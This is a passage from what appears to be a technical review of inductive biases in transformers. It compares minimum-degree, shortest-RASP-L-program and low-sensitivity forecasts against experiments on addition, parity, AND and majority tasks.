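Including the padded layout in the training data creates another frozen leading digit. Both inputs are below 100, so their hundreds digits are always 0, and the hundreds digit of the answer is the carry from the tens. Under digit-dropping, the model should therefore output a 0 or 1 in the hundreds position for every three-digit problem.

Shintani found this behaviour and calls the hundreds position a "carry flag". The model strongly preferred the carry digit to the true hundreds digit and got at most 0.72% of real three-digit problems right. Adding examples aimed at the hundreds position reversed the preference, but accuracy rose only to between 2.5% and 4.5%. An equal amount of extra training data without new content made little difference. Degree therefore predicts the carry error, although Shintani does not use the concept.

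Minimum-degree bias does not predict the model's errors after the targeted training. The model got the first two digits of the answer right in 69% of problems with no carry into the hundreds, but the last two digits were also right in only 5% of those cases. The minimum-degree interpolator would get the last two digits right, because they depend only on the tens and units of the inputs, and training had covered every combination of those digits.

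Shintani attributes the errors to a failure to combine the upper and lower parts of the answer. To test this, he took models that had already had the carry training and gave them equal amounts of different extra data. On problems with no carry into the hundreds, the results were:

| Extra training data | Accuracy | Accuracy when the first two digits were right |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 44.6% |
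| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 45.4% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 54.5% |
| Lower digits together with the correct upper digits | 54.1% | 73.6% |

The last two rows ranked in the same order in a larger, two-layer model, where the most effective data brought accuracy to 73.3%. Of the wrong answers whose first two digits were correct, 95% to 97% were wrong only in the tens digit. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Random mistakes would lean the same way, because the correct tens digit is usually high without a carry and low with one. The direction of the errors therefore does not identify their cause by itself. Training aimed at this error raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.2% on problems with a carry into the thousands.

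Ordinary test scores can hide all of these problems. Two-digit addition involves only 200 local rules, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry. A program that looked up these rules in the training data scored 100% on a random fifth of the sums. A transformer could pass the same test and still fail once the layout changed.

### Learning the highest digit first

The order in which a model learns the digits can also be compared with degree. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The models learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, the reverse of the usual written method, even when they had to output the units first. A pretrained model with a billion parameters showed the same order during fine-tuning, and Xu and colleagues (2024) also saw higher digits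 emerge before lower ones.

In the sum of two bits, the last bit is x₀y₀, which has no degree-1 terms. The carry is ½(1 + x₀ + y₀ − x₀y₀), which does have them, so each input bit alone helps predict the carry. A network that learns low-degree terms first would therefore make progress on the carry before the last bit. The thousands digit of a four-number sum resembles the carry, because larger leading digits make it larger. Counting relevant inputs would instead suggest that the network learns the units digit first, since the units digit depends on four input digits and the thousands digit depends on all twelve.

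Zhao and colleagues explain the order through mutual information, which measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. They prove that the hundreds digit of one input helps to predict the thousands digit of the answer. No single input digit helps to predict the lower answer digits. But once the carry out of a column is known, an input digit in that column does help to predict the answer digit in the same column.

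Degree leads to the same conclusion. In each column,

answer digit = sum of the input digits + incoming carry − 10 × outgoing carry.

The answer digit is therefore a degree-1 function for a model that already represents the carries, but without them it is a remainder modulo 10, which resembles parity. This also fits an experiment that replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The error rate on the lower digits then stayed near 90%, the rate for random guessing. The same happened when the researchers kept the correct answers but removed the thousands digit from the training loss. A calculation that treated each answer digit separately would miss this dependence on the thousands digit, because it gives the units digit the same polynomial in every case.

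The models learned the digits in a different order for multiplication by a single digit. They learned the units digit early and, in parallel, worked down from the highest digit. The units digit of a product depends on only two input digits, and each is informative by itself. For example, an even factor always gives an even product.

A model that learns several parts in parallel can make another kind of recombination error. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to sort four numbers, it sometimes combined digits from two input numbers into one output number. It made these errors in 6.63% of test cases where two digit positions gave opposite orders and in 3.61% where they gave the same order. Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to competition between partly learned skills. They did not withhold a specified set of inputs in this task, so minimum-degree bias cannot be used to predict the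 errors.

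## Short programs and low sensitivity as rival predictors

Polynomial degree measures how simple a function is, regardless of the network that learns it. Two rival accounts also assume that transformers prefer simple functions, but they measure simplicity differently. One uses the length of a program written for the operations of a transformer, and the other uses how often changing a single input bit changes the output.

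### Programs written for a transformer

The same transformer weights can process inputs of different lengths, so if training on short inputs produces weights that carry out a correct general procedure, the network should handle longer inputs too. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues try to identify the procedures that transformers learn easily, and describe them in RASP-L, a small programming language. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, an earlier language whose programs translate into transformer weights.

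A RASP-L program takes a sequence of symbols and computes the next one. It can apply the same function at every position or combine two sequences position by position. It can also imitate attention with an operation called kqv, in which each position selects the positions up to and including itself that meet a condition, and takes the average, minimum or maximum of their values. Programs cannot loop, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Values must be small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot do arithmetic with positions, such as halving the length to find the middle of the input.

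Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer that has mastered its training lengths is likely to succeed on longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can compute the correct next symbol at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can do the same.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The conjecture is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. This idea has the same form as the minimum-degree hypothesis, with program length in place of the degree profile. The researchers claim only that the conjecture predicts behaviour, not that the trained weights resemble the program.

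Sorting takes a single line. The model writes the sorted list one number at a time, and this line computes the next number:

`kqv(x, x, x, gt, reduction='min')`

The line selects every number in the sequence so far that is greater than the latest one and returns the smallest. If the list is 4, 12, 3, 7 and the model has just written 3, the line selects 4, 12 and 7 and returns 4. It works the same way for a list of any length.

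Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks, and the results matched the conjecture on all seven. On the four tasks with short programs, the models generalized to longer inputs. Models trained to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, models did not generalize on counting at all, which is consistent with the third condition. The researchers could find no short program for addition, parity or copying with repeated symbols, and models did not generalize to longer inputs on any of these tasks.

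The copying results are the clearest case in which program length is more informative than degree. If every symbol in a list is different, the model can find the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and output the one that followed it. Models trained on lists of up to 40 symbols copied lists of 50 perfectly. If the list contains only two distinct symbols, this search finds many matches, so the model needs exact positions, and models failed on longer lists. The degree is the same in both versions, because each output symbol is a copy of one input symbol.

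### Why plain parity has no short program

RASP-L allows neither of the two ways to compute parity for inputs of unlimited length. The first reads the bits in order and updates a running answer, which requires a loop. The second adds up all the bits and checks whether the total is even, but totals grow with the length of the input, and a network that has learned to handle totals up to 30 won't necessarily handle 50.

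In the experiments, models trained on plain parity did no better than chance on strings at least five symbols longer than those in training. These models could not fit the training data, so the minimum-degree forecast does not apply to them either.

Written steps help when they replace a loop with a short program for each step. The researchers labelled every bit with a marker and had the model list the marker of each 1, followed by the running parity. After training on strings of up to 40 bits, every model had perfect accuracy on 50-bit strings. A different scratchpad, which wrote the sum of the bits modulo 10 before the answer, still required the model to compute the sum in one step. It made the training data easier to fit but gave no significant improvement on longer strings.

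Addition shows how the training data affect which program is the shortest. If the model writes the units digit first, it can work out each carry from the previous column alone. There is a carry if the two digits there add up to more than 9, or if they add up to 9 and the model wrote a 0 in that column. If the model writes the leading digit first, as is usual, its program has to look ahead through any chain of columns that add up to 9.

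With markers for each place value, models trained with either digit order generalized to longer sums of random numbers. Only those trained with the reversed order also generalized to sums with the longest possible carry chains. Random numbers rarely produce long chains, so a simpler rule that checks only a few columns fits the training data. When the researchers sampled all chain lengths equally often, models trained with the usual order also generalized to these sums.

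The conjecture is harder to apply in practice than minimum degree. Finding the shortest program for a given data set is probably intractable, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so they cannot calculate in advance how varied the data must be. Their failure to find a short program also does not prove that none exists. For a task without a short program, the conjecture predicts that a model will fail but not which wrong answers it will give, whereas the minimum-degree interpolator gives a specific output for every withheld input.

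### The AND counterexample

Zhou and colleagues also constructed a task on which the two accounts give opposite predictions. The target is the logical AND of 20 bits, written as 0 and 1, so it equals 1 if every bit is 1 and 0 otherwise.

During training, the last five bits are always 1. Half the examples consist entirely of 1s. The other half contain a single 0, placed at random among the first 15 bits. The test examples have the same form, except that the single 0 is among the last five bits.

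The minimum-degree interpolator ignores the last five bits, because they are frozen. Its exact form is easy to work out. The training data contain only 16 different inputs, and this function of degree 1 fits them all:

1 − (number of 0s among the first 15 bits).

The RASP-L program for AND is again one line:

`kqv(x, full(x, 0), full(x, 0), equals, default=1)`

The program searches for a 0 anywhere in the input and returns 0 if it finds one and 1 otherwise. Ignoring the last five bits would take extra instructions without improving the fit to the training data.

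| Input | In training? | Correct answer | Minimum-degree forecast | RASP-L forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0 among the first 15 bits | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 among the last five bits | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the test examples consist entirely of 1s, so the minimum-degree interpolator would score 50% and the program would score 100%. The researchers trained a two-layer decoder transformer with four attention heads per layer for 10,000 steps, and it scored 100%, using bits that had never varied in training. The researchers note that the result is specific to transformers and does not hold for multi-layer perceptrons.

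### How much the "boundary case" covers

Abbe and colleagues replied in their 2024 article that such results occur only when the input has no irrelevant bits, or almost none. They cite the four-bit parity experiment, in which a few irrelevant bits restored the bias. Zhou and colleagues do not claim a contradiction either, since neither group says its account holds in all settings.

Whole-string parity, addition and majority are standard tasks for testing models on longer inputs, and none of them has irrelevant inputs. Abbe and colleagues offered minimum-degree bias as an explanation for failures on one of these tasks. If the bias needs irrelevant bits, it cannot explain many of the cases it was meant to explain.

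However, the forecast held on the pointer tasks, cyclic triples and four-digit addition with a leading digit that is always zero, none of which has irrelevant inputs. Having no irrelevant inputs is therefore not enough to make the forecast fail, and the reply does not explain why the frozen bits in the AND task affected the answer while the frozen digit in addition did not.

Other differences could have contributed. Freezing the five bits alone would leave 32,768 possible training inputs, but the AND experiment used 16 of them. The model also had a causal mask and learned to predict symbols, while Abbe and colleagues' transformers had bidirectional attention and learned to output a number. Adding irrelevant bits to the AND task and changing nothing else would test the reply directly.

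In the missing-digit experiments, models that had never seen a 5 in one position still answered most of the affected sums correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar reason for this, that the simplest program for a transformer may be one that treats all digit positions alike. But a preference for such programs should also have led the models in the digit-dropping experiments to use the thousands digit. One possible explanation is that Zhou and colleagues place several examples in each training sequence and shift them at random in their main experiments, which encourages a network to treat positions alike. They did not place several examples together in the AND experiment, though, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

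### Representing a procedure and learning it

A short program shows that a transformer can represent a procedure, but not that training will find it. Abbe and colleagues make this distinction in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*. In their main example, the 2n points of a graph form either one large cycle or two cycles of equal size, and the model must decide whether two of the points are connected.

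A transformer with enough layers can represent the solution, but training became much harder as n grew. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once n reached 7. This happens because any n − 1 connections look the same in both kinds of graph, so examining a few of them does not help the model.

This does not refute the RASP-L conjecture, because the conjecture requires a short program without loops. Zhou and colleagues removed operations from the original RASP because it allowed programs that transformers can represent but have difficulty learning. The conjecture therefore depends on whether they chose the right restrictions, and they admit that some may seem contrived.

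A model that learns the steps of a task easily may still fail on longer problems. The model learned the cycle task quickly when it wrote out the path from one point to the other, but after training on paths of six steps, it failed on paths of 12. A program that looks up the next point on the path would have worked for both lengths. But every training path had six steps, so a rule that works only for that length would also have fit the data. The failure resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in counting, and it falls under the third condition of their conjecture. With the inductive scratchpad, which hides all but the latest step, the model did extend to the longer paths.

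### Low sensitivity

The other rival measure is sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually, and its overall sensitivity is the average over all inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), by Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, proposes that transformers favour functions with low sensitivity. The parity of d bits has the highest possible sensitivity, d, because flipping any bit changes the output. A function that depends on only k bits has a sensitivity of at most k.

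Sensitivity and degree are closely related. Sensitivity is the sum of the influences of all the bits, and this sum counts each term's squared coefficient once for every bit in the term:

sensitivity = Σ |T| f̂(T)²,

where |T| is the number of bits in the term. If the outputs are +1 or −1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, and sensitivity is the average degree of the terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. For the majority of three bits, it is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5.

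The degree profile gives absolute priority to the highest degree, however small the coefficient there, while sensitivity takes an average. For example, the AND of 20 bits has the maximum degree, 20, but a sensitivity of only about 0.00004, because almost every input has the answer 0 and so do all its neighbours.

Bhattamishra and colleagues focus on test inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A forecast for a gap requires an added assumption, such as that the network learns the interpolator with the lowest sensitivity. The forecasts below are this report's own calculations under that assumption.

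For the AND task, choosing the rule with the lowest sensitivity gives the right answer. Among all pairs of 20-bit inputs that differ in one bit, any rule that outputs both 0 and 1 must give different answers on at least 20 pairs. The AND of all 20 bits reaches this minimum, because its output changes only between the input of all 1s and that input's 20 neighbours. The AND of the first 15 bits gives different answers on 480 pairs. So although the experiment is evidence against minimum degree, it does not favour short programs over low sensitivity.

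### Counting changes on parity and majority

On two-bit parity without (−1, −1), a function with outputs of ±1 can take either value at the missing corner. Choosing +1 gives parity, which has an average sensitivity of 2, while −1 gives AND, which has an average sensitivity of 1 because the missing corner then agrees with both of its neighbours. Lowest sensitivity therefore predicts −1, which has the same sign as the minimum-degree prediction of −3.

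The three-bit majority without (−1, −1) on the first two bits has two missing corners. Both training neighbours of each missing corner have an answer equal to its third bit. Copying these answers adds only one disagreement, between the two missing corners, and gives a sensitivity of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the true majority. The forecast signs again match those for minimum degree, so both accounts predict 50% accuracy.

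For longer inputs, suppose that training covers every input with at most r bits equal to −1 and that the answer depends only on the number of −1s. Repeating the answer for r −1s on all longer inputs adds no disagreements, so this choice has the lowest sensitivity. For parity, it gives the same answer at every withheld length, with the same sign as the minimum-degree forecast.

The same reasoning applies to the language models that Anil and colleagues trained on 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones. Lowest sensitivity and minimum degree predict the same answers below and above that range. They would also agree for a range of 11 to 19, so changing the range could not separate them.

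The low-sensitivity and minimum-degree accounts can make different predictions for seven-bit majority. If training includes inputs with up to five −1s, the lowest-sensitivity function correctly gives inputs with six or seven −1s the same answer as those with five, while the minimum-degree prediction has the wrong sign. If the limit is three, four or six −1s, the two accounts predict the same sign for every input.

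### Where low sensitivity fails

Existing experiments distinguish between the accounts in another way. The table uses the four-bit parity x₀x₁x₂x₃ with x₀ frozen at +1 and compares three ways to answer when x₀ is −1.

| Answer when x₀ = −1 | Resulting function | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| the correct one, −x₁x₂x₃ | full parity | 4 |
| the same as when x₀ = +1 | x₁x₂x₃ (minimum degree) | 3 |
| the same constant every time | parity on one half, constant on the other | 2 |

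A constant on the withheld half gives the lowest sensitivity, because it removes every disagreement within that half while adding a few with the training half. Transformers instead learned x₁x₂x₃ or, without irrelevant bits, came close to full parity, which has the highest sensitivity of any four-bit function.

The comparison becomes more precise if the outputs can be any numbers, as they could in these experiments. The sensitivity formula still applies, and minimising sensitivity makes each withheld output the average of the outputs on neighbouring inputs. For two-bit parity, both neighbours of the withheld input have output −1, so the predicted output is exactly −1.

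For the weighted pairs x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, flipping any one of the three bits turns a withheld input into a training input. Each product changes sign under two of these flips and stays the same under the third, so the average of the target over the three training inputs is −⅓ of its value at the withheld input. The minimum-degree function gives −1 times the target there.

The next table compares the squared errors of the two forecasts with those that Ma and colleagues measured.

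| Task | Inputs averaged | Minimum degree | Lowest sensitivity | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity | all | 4 | 1 | 1.41 ± 0.25 |
| Majority | all | 1 | 0.31 | 0.35 ± 0.22 |
| Cyclic triples | all | 8 | 1.60 | 4.00 ± 2.48 |
| Weighted pairs | withheld | 19.25 | 8.56 | 14.98 ± 0.26 |

All four measurements lie between the two forecasts. The first two are closer to the lowest-sensitivity forecast, but they depend on the earlier assumption that the test inputs were a uniform sample. The weighted pairs do not depend on that assumption, and the networks' outputs on them were about −0.76 times the target, which is closer to the minimum-degree forecast.

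Abbe and colleagues' transformers favour minimum degree more clearly. Their error on cyclic triples was 8.14, close to 8 and far from 1.60. On two-bit parity, the coefficient of x₀x₁ was close to 0, while lowest sensitivity requires ½. Low sensitivity therefore cannot replace degree as the general rule. It might describe part of the leakage in networks like Ma and colleagues', but a higher learning rate could have produced the same errors without any preference for low sensitivity.

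### One bias may not suit every task

A single measure of simplicity can succeed on all these tasks only if transformers' biases stay much the same across designs. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a small design change can alter these biases. They replaced two fixed nonlinear functions in a transformer, the activation function and the softmax in attention, with flexible curves. They first trained the curves along with the weights on one task, using separate data for the curves. They then froze the curves and used them in new networks trained from scratch on the same task or a different one.

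On small algorithmic tasks, the new designs often learned much faster than the standard transformer. On four-digit addition, for example, they needed only a third to a half as many training steps. They also varied less between runs. But few of the benefits carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones such as addition with digits in the usual and the reversed order. Many designs did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they had not been optimised for.

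The researchers also tried to improve copying on longer lists. They trained the weights on lists of 2 to 10 symbols and the curves on lists of 2 to 15, then tested new networks on lists of 16 to 20. A standard transformer failed completely beyond its training lengths. A position method called ALiBi helped somewhat, and the optimised curves raised accuracy further without solving the task. This shows that a network's design can carry information about how to extend a rule, although the extrapolation was not from short lists alone, because the curves were trained on lists of up to 15 symbols.

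These results fit the earlier finding that the ReLU activation removes the preference for degree 3 over degree 4 in random-feature models. They also count against any forecast that does not account for the network's design. The degree profile depends only on the function and its encoding, so it gives the same prediction for a standard transformer and one with optimised activation functions. RASP-L accounts for attention and the fixed number of layers, but not the activation function. Teney and colleagues did not measure degree, sensitivity or program length, so their experiments do not show which of these changed with the design.

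### The forecasts side by side

Program length does not clearly predict what a model will learn in most of the small gaps in this comparison. Once a RASP-L program has brought two bits to the same position, it can apply any function to them in one step. Parity, AND and x₀ + x₁ − 1 then have equally short programs, so the conjecture gives no reason to expect one over the others. The conjecture is also about transformers with a causal mask, but most of the experiments on these gaps used bidirectional attention.

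Seven-bit majority, by contrast, has a short program that counts the bits of each kind and compares the totals, so extrapolation should succeed unless a shorter program also fits the training data. The table gives the three forecasts and the transformer results for each task. The RASP-L entries are this report's reading of the conjecture, except those for AND and longer parity.

| Task and gap | Minimum degree | Lowest sensitivity | Shortest RASP-L program | Observed |
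|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 20 bits, last five always 1 | ignores the last five; 50% accuracy | AND of all 20; 100% | AND of all 20; 100% | 100% |
| Two-bit parity without (−1, −1) | −3; 0% | −1; 0% | no clear forecast | 0%; close to −3 in one study, about −1.4 in another |
| Three-bit majority without (−1, −1) on two bits | 50% | 50% | no clear forecast | 60.1 ± 22.3% |
| Cyclic triples without (−1, −1, −1) | error of 8 | error of 1.60 | no clear forecast | 8.14 in one study, 4.00 in another |
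| Four-bit parity, one bit frozen | ignores the frozen bit | constant on the withheld half | no clear forecast | ignores the bit if some inputs are irrelevant; nearly correct if none are |
| Parity with more −1s than in training | one constant sign | the same constant sign | failure, with no specific answer | accuracy swings between 0% and nearly 100% in fine-tuned language models |
| Seven-bit majority, up to five −1s in training | wrong at six and seven | correct | correct | not tested |
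| Four-digit addition, first digit always 0 | drops the first digit | not calculated | failure, with no specific answer | drops the first digit |
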